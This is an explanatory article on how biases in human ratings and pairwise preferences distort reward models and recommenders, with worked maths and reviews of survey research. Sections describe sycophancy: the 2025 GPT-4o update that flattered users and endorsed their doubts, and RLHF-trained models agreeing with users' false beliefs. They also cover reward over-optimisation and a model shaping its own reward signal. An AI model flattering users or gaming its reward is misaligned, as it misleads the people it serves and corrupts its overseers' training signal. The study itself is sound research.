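# Known distortions in self-reported preferences and satisfaction ratings used as training signals

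## How people's stated feedback trains a system

Stated feedback is what people say when a company or researcher invites them to judge something, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, a choice between two chatbot replies, or an answer to a satisfaction survey. Clicks, purchases and viewing time record what people do. Companies that run chatbots and recommender systems collect both, and they rely on stated feedback where they cannot write down what they want. No formula can identify a helpful reply, but most people can tell which of two replies they like better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with such feedback, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify in this way.

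Training a system on people's ratings and stated preferences assumes that these answers track the underlying value of the item, meaning how good the reply, film or post is for the person by the standard the system ought to serve. They often do. But survey researchers, psychologists and economists have documented distortions in such answers for decades, and many of these distortions run in a consistent direction. A system trained on the answers can learn the distortions too.

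### The kinds of feedback and who gives them

A numerical rating places one item on a scale, the most familiar being one to five stars. Customers rate what they bought or watched, and annotators paid to judge items may score a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5. Thumbs and emoji reactions are coarser and come mainly from users, who can tap them without leaving the conversation. Lambert counts a positive or negative mark on a single reply among the most common ways to collect feedback on a chatbot in everyday use.

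The standard feedback format for training language models is the pairwise comparison, in which a respondent sees two items and says which is better. The interface often also asks how much better it is. One five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic interface had eight points and therefore no tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training, which discards the degree of preference. Annotators supply much of this data, and users supply some. ChatGPT has asked users to choose between two replies shown side by side, and image generators such as Midjourney learn from which of several pictures a user picks.

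In satisfaction surveys, users rate a whole experience, such as a support conversation or a month of using a service. They answer after the event, so their ratings depend on memory, unlike comparisons of two texts on a screen.

Feedback from users and feedback from annotators have different weaknesses. Users know what they wanted from a reply, but they give feedback only when they feel like it. Annotators judge whatever replies they are given, usually to prompts written by strangers, and follow written instructions that the buyer of the data has agreed with a vendor. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, reports that it is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies to it. The worry is that this person is more easily swayed than a third party by sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy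 or good advice.

### One comparison on its way through a chatbot's training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that can already answer questions in a conversational format. Suppose someone asks it how to sleep better, an example Lambert uses to illustrate differences in format. Reply A is one sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a quiet bedroom. Reply B has headings, a numbered list of steps for tonight and a second list of daily habits. An annotator reads both and picks B. The dataset now contains the question, both replies and her choice, but not her reasons.

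Developers next train a reward model to predict human feedback. It is usually a copy of the language model, modified to return a single score for a prompt and reply. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first.

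Only then does the annotator's choice reach the chatbot. The language model generates replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

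Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training. The second term measures how far the new model's replies have drifted from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and maximizing its score without the penalty produces replies that score well but serve people badly.

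The reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, learned from comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts. The final training stage used about 31,000 prompts, and in it the reward model scored replies that no annotator had judged. The annotators' preferences influenced those scores only through the features the reward model had learned. If annotators preferred a reply partly because its list looked thorough, the reward model may go on to favour lists in answers about tax or bereavement. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, but the annotators' choices still steer the result.

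Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can enter at the same point. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal from users' thumbs ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The company's early assessment was that several changes, not only the thumbs signal, had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A trial with a small group of users had not revealed the problem, perhaps because it also relied on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and those users liked the model.

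### One star rating on its way through a recommender

A ranking system orders items for a user by predicted ratings or other signals. One classic design predicts a viewer's rating of a film by adding four numbers: the average of all ratings, an adjustment for how generously the viewer rates, an adjustment for how highly the film is rated in general, and a term for the match between the viewer's tastes and the film's character, both inferred from everyone's past ratings. If these numbers are 3.6, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.1, the predicted rating is 3.8. If the viewer gives the film four stars, training slightly raises both adjustments and the match term to narrow the 0.2 gap. The system then predicts a rating for every film the viewer has not seen and displays the films with the highest predictions, in order.

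Her four-star rating also changes other people's lists, because it raises the film's allowance for everyone and, through the match term, affects viewers with similar histories. Since people mostly rate what a service shows them, the current ordering also influences which ratings it receives later. Large recommenders now combine ratings with clicks, viewing time and other behaviour, so each rating has less influence than it once did. The damage is also limited because a recommender of this kind can only reorder existing films. RLHF, by contrast, changes the items themselves, and a quirk in the feedback can affect replies to future requests.

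### What happens when a person answers

Both pipelines treat the answer as a measurement. Survey methodologists study how to collect accurate answers and know a good deal about how such measurements fail. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, urge machine-learning researchers to use that knowledge. They argue that annotation already resembles a web survey, since a person sees a prompt on a screen and picks from a closed set of options. The resemblance is closest in RLHF, where annotators give opinions. Surveys and annotation also both require that each answer reflect the respondent's actual judgement and that the respondents as a group represent the relevant population. Annotators do not automatically meet the second requirement. For example, 22% of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi.

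Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel between surveys and annotation is imperfect. A survey asks many different questions and then ends, while annotators repeat nearly identical tasks until they choose to quit. Surveys also estimate figures for a population, whereas training data has to support predictions about items nobody has judged. Much of their argument is still hypothesis. For instance, they know of no research on whether plainer wording improves annotation. The existing experiments mostly concern annotators who flag hateful or offensive tweets, and they support the argument. Screen layout changed both the labels and the accuracy of models trained on them, and annotators flagged fewer tweets as a session went on. Comparisons of chatbot replies may show similar effects, but that is only a reasonable guess.

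Survey research's central tool is a four-step model of how people answer questions. When a pop-up asks, "How satisfied were you with this conversation, from 1 to 5?", the respondent must first understand the question and decide whether "satisfied" refers to the tone or the outcome. Next she recalls the conversation, then forms a judgement from what she remembers. Last, she maps that judgement to one of the five numbers. She can also return to an earlier step, since the wording of the options may change how she interprets the question.

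Answering questions carefully takes effort, and many people satisfice, meaning they answer with the least effort that will pass. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents leave some options unread in tick-all-that-apply questions, and they take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Some respondents give the same answer all the way down a grid. Others learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start to answer "no". Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey professionals, suggest that annotators may be even more prone to satisficing because their task is so repetitive. An annotator in a hurry might read only the opening lines of two replies and choose on that basis. That would fit a bias Lambert lists in preference data, in which the beginning of a reply has a disproportionate effect on which reply is preferred,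 though the bias could have other explanations.

The four steps also give a place to each of the six distortions that matter most for ratings and comparisons.

| Distortion | What goes wrong | Step where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical bias | The answer has no consequences, so the respondent neglects costs that would count in a real choice | Forming a judgement |
| Social desirability | The respondent gives the answer that makes her look good | Mapping to an option |
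| Acquiescence | The respondent agrees or says yes whatever the content | Forming a judgement, which she cuts short |
| Anchoring | A number or label already on view pulls the answer towards it | Forming a judgement |
| Peak-end effects | The most intense moment and the ending dominate the memory of an experience | Recalling |
| Scale artefacts | The number, wording or layout of the options shifts the answer | Mapping to an option |

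The steps overlap. For example, anchoring can also act at the last step, when an annotator accepts a suggested label without forming her own view. Still, the step at which an error occurs affects what a designer can do about it. In the two mapping errors, the respondent may hold a sound judgement but report it inaccurately, so privacy or a better set of options can recover it. Errors of recall call for asking sooner or showing the item again. Peak-end effects should therefore distort a survey about an hour-long conversation much more than a comparison of two short replies. Errors of judgement are harder to fix because the respondent has no better answer to give, and the remedy has to change the question or the stakes.

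### How far current systems still depend on people

Less of the training signal passes through these four steps than in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now use rewards from programs that compare the answer with a known solution or run tests, without human ratings. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that popularised this approach, used such problems, and its developers added reward models for general preferences only in the last stage. Elsewhere, language models stand in for annotators by comparing replies or grading them against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement less than a cent.

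Human feedback is still used in training, though. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the inputs to reinforcement learning and allows for training on chats that users submit with a thumbs rating. The same model's system card describes paid crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". Google (2026) lists human-preference data in the later training of Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It covers users' interactions and material from vendors and professionals but does not mention ratings. The balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. Human judgement probably matters most where no program can check the result, such as for tone, tact and whether advice was useful.

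Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI data is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. The claim about human data is hard to reconcile with survey research, in which people's errors often go in the same direction. Replacing people with a language model does not remove those errors. Eckman and colleagues report that language models used as annotators also show acquiescence and social desirability bias, and that they prefer whichever option comes first.

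## Which answering errors change what the system learns

Some consistent errors don't harm a system that learns from people. An annotator who scores every reply one point too high still makes the same choice between any two replies. If most annotators slightly overrate replies with bulleted lists, the error in each rating is smaller, but the chatbot learns to write lists.

A simple equation for an answer separates the two cases:

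$$y = a + s\,(u + bz) + e$$

The respondent's answer is $y$, and the item's underlying value is $u$. The letter $z$ is a feature that changes answers without adding value, such as list formatting on a reply that reads just as well without it, and $b$ is the strength of its effect. The answer also depends on the respondent's leniency $a$, how widely she spreads her answers across the scale $s$ (some people use all five stars, others only three and four) and random noise $e$, which would differ if she answered again. Errors from $a$ and $s$ are respondent-level biases, because they shift or stretch all of one person's answers. The term $bz$ is an item-linked bias, and because $z$ is a feature of the item, a system can learn to produce or favour it.

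In real answers, several features act at once, and $b$ varies from person to person. The equation also takes the respondents as given, so it leaves out selection bias, and it assumes that each person has a stable $u$ to report.

### What a comparison cancels

When one person compares items A and B, her choice depends on the difference between her two answers:

$$y_A - y_B = s\left[(u_A - u_B) + b(z_A - z_B)\right] + (e_A - e_B)$$

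A rater's leniency cancels out when she compares two items, but it remains in her star ratings. Recommender systems therefore adjust for generous raters, although this is harder because people also use rating scales differently.

Turning this gap into a probability requires an assumption about the noise. If the difference between the two random errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula:

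$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

A reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 88% if it is 2 higher. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Suppose reply A is worth 1.0 and reply B is worth 1.2. With accurate judgements, annotators would choose A 45% of the time. Now suppose A has a list and B does not, and the list adds 0.5 to how good A seems. A now seems 0.3 better than B (1.5 − 1.2), and annotators choose it 57% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will score A 0.3 above B, when it should score A 0.2 below.

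Stretch cannot cause such a reversal. A respondent with $s = 2$ doubles every gap, so without the list bias she would choose A 40% of the time instead of 45%. She looks more certain but still prefers B. Random noise does not cause a lasting reversal either. With 100 comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a true 45% could easily show up as 50%. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point. But the larger sample would also make the biased estimate of 57% more precise, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong winner.

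Since people differ in $b$, the system learns roughly the average. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a version of this for chatbots trained on pairwise comparisons. A chatbot can learn the bias that annotators share, because that bias depends only on the prompt and the reply, but it can't learn one annotator's deviation from the average, because its input doesn't identify the annotator.

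Common practice relies on annotators' biases cancelling out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes one reading of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each annotator judges consistently with her own bias and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the task. This works well enough if the biases centre on zero. But in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions could all drift in the same direction. They propose an audit but have not measured the effect. Any other shared bias would cause the same problem. Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data, but a shared bias also increases agreement.

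Raters' preference for longer replies shows roughly how large a shared preference can be. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate from two public collections of human feedback, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A language model told to prefer longer replies matched about 57% of the human choices in each. Some of those longer replies were presumably better, so the figure does not measure bias alone.

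### Choosing the best of sixteen

A small bias in the scores becomes more serious when a system uses them to select replies. The simplest kind of selection is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model drafts N replies and the system returns the one with the highest score. The effect of the bias is easy to calculate if both value and bias are normally distributed across the replies.

Write the score as $p = u + q$, where $q = bz$ is the bias. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is $1.766\,\sigma_p$ above that of a typical candidate. To find how much of this lead is true value, note that when two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one rises or falls in a straight line with the other. Here the slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(u,p)/\sigma_p^2$. Multiplying the slope by the lead gives

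$$\Delta u = 1.766\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,p)}{\sigma_p} = 1.766\,\frac{\sigma_u^2 + \rho\,\sigma_u\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_q^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_u\sigma_q}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between value and bias. Replacing $\sigma_u^2$ with $\sigma_q^2$ in the numerator gives the change in bias.

Let value have a standard deviation of 1. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no correlation with value, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25} = 1.118$. True value then rises by 1.766 × 1/1.118 = 1.58 and bias by 1.766 × 0.25/1.118 = 0.39. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with value, the covariance between value and bias is −1.2. The score then has a variance of 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, or a standard deviation of 1.612, and its covariance with value is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. True value falls by 1.766 × 0.2/1.612 = 0.22.

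| Standard deviation of bias | Correlation with value | Change in true value | Change in bias | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.58 | +0.39 | +1.97 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.07 | +2.85 |

In the middle row, selection still helps, and users lose about a tenth of the possible gain. In the last row, they would do better with a reply picked at random. Replies with more of the feature tend to be worse there, as when flattery replaces a needed correction. The bias also varies so much that a high score mostly indicates bias. In this model, selection lowers true value whenever $-\rho\,\sigma_q$ exceeds $\sigma_u$. Adding candidates then increases the loss, which grows from 0.22 to 0.40 with 1,000 candidates. The score still improves most in the last row, so a developer who watched only the score would not see the loss.

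### What the normal curve leaves out

Under these assumptions, true value either keeps rising with selection or keeps falling. In practice, it often rises and then falls while the score continues to climb, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer means it is doing better at the intended goal.

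The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then selected replies with the small models and checked the results against the gold one. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve

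$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift that developers penalise in training, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The first term is the gain and the second is a loss that eventually outgrows it. The labels in this experiment contained no errors, since the reply with the higher gold score always won. Over-optimisation can therefore arise merely because a reward model learns correct labels imperfectly. Any bias in people's answers comes on top of that.

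Gao and colleagues also derived the result in the middle row of the table, for a score equal to the true value plus independent normal noise. They pointed out that such noise cannot explain the fall they observed, so the errors either had a different distribution or depended on the true value.

The tail of the error distribution matters most, because selection picks extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, for which huge values are much more common than under a normal curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and value is not, an extremely high score probably comes from one enormous error, and the reply may be no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward this way with almost no drift from the original model, so the drift penalty does not prevent it. If the errors are light-tailed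 and independent of value, true value can keep rising as the penalty weakens. The scores of two open reward models looked roughly normal in most of their tests, which is some evidence against heavy tails. But they think independence probably fails in practice, and the last row of the table shows how much that can matter even without heavy tails.

A normal curve also describes many features poorly because they are either present or absent. For example, a reply either agrees with the user's false belief or doesn't. If nearly all candidate replies are the same in this respect, selecting among them can do little to change how often the feature appears, however strong the bias.

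### Training on systematically wrong labels

Reinforcement learning can amplify a bias more than choosing among 16 drafts does. In the exact solution to the RLHF training objective, a bias of size $c$ towards a feature multiplies the odds of a reply with the feature, relative to an otherwise identical reply without it, by $e^{c/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the drift penalty. If annotators have a bias of $c = 0.5$ towards lists, they would pick the reply with a list 62% of the time when two replies are equally good. With $\beta = 0.1$, chosen for illustration, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a list by $e^5$, or about 148, so a model that used lists in half of such cases would end up using them in 99%. Actual training usually stops short of the exact solution, but this is how a mild preference among annotators can become a fixed habit in the chatbot.

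Ferrara and colleagues tested the effect with biases of known size. They signed replies with first names that signal gender and race but were unrelated to the replies' quality, then simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured women's names by about 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A small language model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before preference training and 96% of the time after direct preference optimisation on the simulated choices.

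With 227 real annotators, the results were less uniform. They favoured longer replies and replies with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists) about equally strongly. Training made the small model's replies about a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments), but hardly changed the share with Markdown. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore does not predict on its own how much training will change the chatbot's replies.

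A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) helps to explain why. Under light training pressure, a behaviour becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured across the replies the model already tends to give. This covariance is closely related to the one in the best-of-16 formula, with the behaviour in place of true value. A feature that annotators like will spread slowly if it hardly varies across the model's replies, or if it tends to come with something they dislike.

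They applied the idea to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As predicted, increasing the number of candidates in best-of-N sampling led to more sycophantic answers on those questions and fewer on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority, which an overall average could hide.

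Shapira and colleagues also show that counting wins is a poor way to find such a bias. Under Bradley-Terry, the bias depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing reply wins), so a few lopsided pairings can outweigh many close ones. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. They win most comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model will on average slightly favour correction.

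Random label errors have a much milder effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with up to 300,000 comparisons and, in some runs, random mistakes in the labels. The achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the model could drift far enough to use them. Random mistakes did not change the form of this relationship. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable improvement by only about 22%, but the extra data does keep helping. If the labels share a bias, the extra data instead helps the reward model fit the wrong target, $u + bz$, more closely.

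### Why more feedback cannot separate value from bias

A developer cannot estimate $b$ from the comparisons and subtract it, because replacing $u$ with $u + cz$ and $b$ with $b - c$, for any number $c$, leaves every answer the same. In the earlier example, lists may be worthless and annotators may overrate them by 0.5, or lists may really be worth 0.5 because they make a reply easier to follow, and the annotators may be right. The predicted share choosing A is 57% in both cases, so collecting more comparisons cannot show which is true.

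Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a reward function as identifiable from preference data if an unlimited and exhaustive set of comparisons would contain enough information to recover an equivalent one. Some failures are harmless, such as being unable to tell whether ten points have been added to every Bradley-Terry score. This one matters because $c$ determines whether the chatbot should write more lists.

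Having many annotators only partly helps. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, if annotators judge enough pairs in common, an analyst can work out from their choices how much more one annotator favours a feature than another does. The choices don't determine how much annotators favour it on average. An analyst can therefore identify someone who is unusually fond of lists, but cannot tell whether the group as a whole is too fond of them.

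Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They describe a person as a set of goals plus a "planner", the biased process that turns goals into actions. With a suitable planner, any goals fit any behaviour. Someone who always picks the better reply might want good replies, or she might want bad ones and be wrong every time. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second one, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost no complexity. Inferring preferences therefore requires what they call normative assumptions, which are premises about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, though, which suggests that they already share many of these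 premises.

A related confusion can arise even when respondents have no bias, because the labels in all comparison data record which reply won but not the reason. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, on prompts containing the words "can you", its better replies tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. Another language model judged the replies on helpfulness and harmlessness. When two replies were otherwise alike, the judge preferred the one without the word in 79% of cases. But among the trained model's own replies, those with "AI" usually won because they tended to be better. Survey respondents who judged such replies picked one with the word over one without it in 36% of cases, and did the reverse in only about 1%. A reward model trained on the judge's rankings then gave higher scores to replies with "AI", even when the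 content was otherwise similar. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of replies with the word from 20% to 60%. With a weaker link between the word and quality, the share rose from 11% to 33%, and with no link it did not rise. The experimenters created the link deliberately, and whether such links arise in ordinary training is an open question.

### What outside information can do

The comparisons don't contain the missing fact, so it has to come from elsewhere, and the easiest source is a decision by the developer. In Ferrara and colleagues' method, the developer declares that a feature should not count, and a separate bias term is estimated for it during training. In the experiment with names, this removed 81–95% of the shift. Unless the developer sets a different target, the method keeps the feature as common as it was before preference training, including any bias already present. *From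 Constitutions to Control* (2026) takes a similar approach with a reward built from a list of named behaviours. When fitted to a language model's preferences without constraints, the reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the written principles that guided those preferences discouraged it. The proposed remedy is to forbid positive weights on behaviours the developer has marked as undesirable. Both methods depend on someone naming the right features in advance.

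Matched pairs of replies, which differ in one feature and little else, show how strongly that feature affects a judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used them to compare people with preference models, which stand in for human judges. Across the biases tested, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Human judgements are therefore useful for catching errors that a model has added or exaggerated, but they cannot show whether the majority is right to care about the feature.

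For that, the developer needs judgements or outcomes that do not share the bias, such as an expert's careful verdict or a test of whether the advice worked. They are usually scarce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study how to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones, which in their experiments come from language models. The trusted labels reveal how far the cheap ones are off, but a correction based on a handful of cases is itself noisy. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best weight on the correction is approximately

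$$\lambda = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the bias of the cheap labels, $n$ is the number of trusted labels and $S/n$ is the noise in the correction. If the cheap labels are nearly right and $n$ is small, it is better to tolerate some bias. A developer who insists on removing all of it faces an error that shrinks only as the trusted set grows, however many cheap labels are available.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of single replies against two fixed thresholds, which set the zero point and unit of the reward scale. If the same annotators supply those judgements, their shared fondness for lists will affect the new judgements too, so the extra information will not correct that bias.

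Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several features that each partly indicate quality, so suppressing one redirects training towards the others. Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied an existing length penalty at its published strength. The small model's replies shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, while the share with Markdown formatting rose from 58% to 70%.

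## Hypothetical bias, when an answer has no consequences

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is real. Economists have measured it in hundreds of comparisons by asking one group what it would pay and making another group pay. The real payments provide an outside benchmark, which comparisons of chatbot replies lack. People usually overstate what they would pay, but not always. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a two-part review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), reports several studies of travel time in which drivers stated a lower value for a saved minute than their real choices implied.

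### A group that answers and a group that pays

In a typical experiment, researchers show the same product, such as a mug, to two randomly chosen groups. People in one group state the most they would pay, with no obligation to buy. The other group answers the same question under rules that can oblige people to buy. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) describe the usual rules in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, each person states a maximum, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than that maximum, the person must buy the mug at the drawn price; otherwise, they can't buy it.

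Under these rules, a participant in the paying group does best by stating what the mug is really worth to her. Suppose that is $8. If she says $11 and the draw is $10, she pays $10 for a mug worth $8 to her. If she says $5 and the draw is $6, she misses the chance to buy it for $6. Saying $8 avoids both mistakes. The first group's answers are hypothetical, so neither mistake has consequences for them. If that group says $10.80 on average and the paying group says $8, the ratio of stated to real value is 1.35.

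For products that differ in several ways, researchers often use a choice experiment. Respondents choose repeatedly between a few options with different features and prices, and they can often choose none. The analyst then works out how much each feature matters to them. In the paying version, the researcher draws one of these choices at random and the respondent has to buy what she picked.

### How large the gap is

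*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid in 28 studies that used the same method for both values and reported both in money. The mean ratio of stated to real value was consistent with the factor of two or three that many economists had believed, but the median was only 1.35. Later reviews report different averages. Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of 21% for consumer goods. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, by Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), covered private and public goods together. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, by Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), was written with health economics in mind and reported the highest average.

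| Review | Evidence | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | 2.60 | 1.35 | – |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 effect sizes | – | – | 1.21 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | 2.11 | 1.41 | – |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | 3.2 | – | 1.79 |

The means and medians differ so much because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few extreme studies largely determine the mean, while the median describes a typical study. For example, five studies with ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8.0 would have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.63. In the data Murphy and colleagues used, the ratio ran from 0.76 to 25.08. A ratio can be extreme just because the real value is small. If people say they would pay $2 but actually pay 10 cents, the ratio is 20,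 although the gap is less than two dollars.

The figure of 3.2 also needs care, because the estimate fell to 1.79 when Kanya and colleagues pooled the ratios with a statistical model. They also found that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in other ways, so whether people had to pay may not explain the whole gap.

Reviewers agree less about what makes the bias larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more of it for expensive products, perhaps because a budget limits only people who have to pay. Murphy and colleagues also found that it grew with the amount stated. They cite predicted ratios of stated to actual value of about 1 for a stated $10 and 2 for a stated $32.50, but their simplest model predicts 1.84 at $7.18. Some of this pattern may be mechanical, since a study in which people happen to state very high amounts will also tend to have a high ratio. The two reviews contradict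 each other on whether asking the same people both the hypothetical and the real question reduces the bias.

### Whether to buy, and which to choose

The evidence from choice experiments varies by field. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 papers that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Twelve of the 14 transport papers found significant bias, and neither of the other two involved money. Eleven of the 18 papers on consumer goods also found significant bias, while the environmental papers were divided. In health, seven of ten papers found little or no bias, and nearly all of them used real decisions by patients, doctors or health authorities as the benchmark.

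Across fields, people overstate whether they would buy at all more often than they misstate which option they prefer. In an experiment with steaks, people in the hypothetical group overstated their willingness to buy, but the extra amounts they said they would pay for one steak over another showed no significant bias. An experiment with salmon gave the same result. When researchers asked for donations to restore land after a wildfire, the share who agreed was three times as high in the hypothetical group as in the paying group.

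This may also explain a conflict between the reviews. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), which covers 131 studies, found the same. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite, with about ten percentage points more bias in choice-based methods. To estimate the most people would pay from such choices, an analyst looks for the price at which the product is just as attractive as buying nothing. If hypothetical shoppers pick "none of these" too rarely, that price comes out too high, even if they choose accurately between products.

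If the pattern carries over to feedback, a thumbs-up is more prone to hypothetical bias than a pairwise comparison, because it resembles a decision to buy. Choices between products can also be biased. In one food experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, taste information had more influence on people who had to buy and eat the food, while health-risk information had more influence on those who did not.

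### When overstatement changes a ranking

Such a difference between features matters more to a ranking system than the average overstatement. Suppose a viewer would really pay $10 to see a comedy and $7 for a documentary. A service asks what she would pay for each and puts the film with the higher answer first.

| | Comedy | Documentary | Film in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 10 | 7 | Comedy |
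| Both overstated by a factor of 1.5 | 15 | 10.5 | Comedy |
| Overstated by factors of 1.2 and 2.0 | 12 | 14 | Documentary |

In the middle row, she overstates both values by half, and the order is still right. In the last row, she overstates the documentary more, perhaps because she likes the idea of spending an evening learning something, and the order reverses. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the two exaggeration factors (here 2.0/1.2, or 1.67) is greater than the ratio of the real values (10/7, or 1.43). When the real values are close, a small difference in exaggeration is enough. For example, films worth $10 and $9, overstated by factors of 1.2 and 1.35, are reported as worth $12.00 and $12.15.

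The common factor works like the stretch in the equation for an answer, and the difference between the factors is an item-linked bias. A common factor can still cause harm when a system decides whether to recommend anything, or when it adds stated preferences to another signal, such as viewing time, that is not exaggerated in the same way.

### Why people answer differently when nothing is at stake

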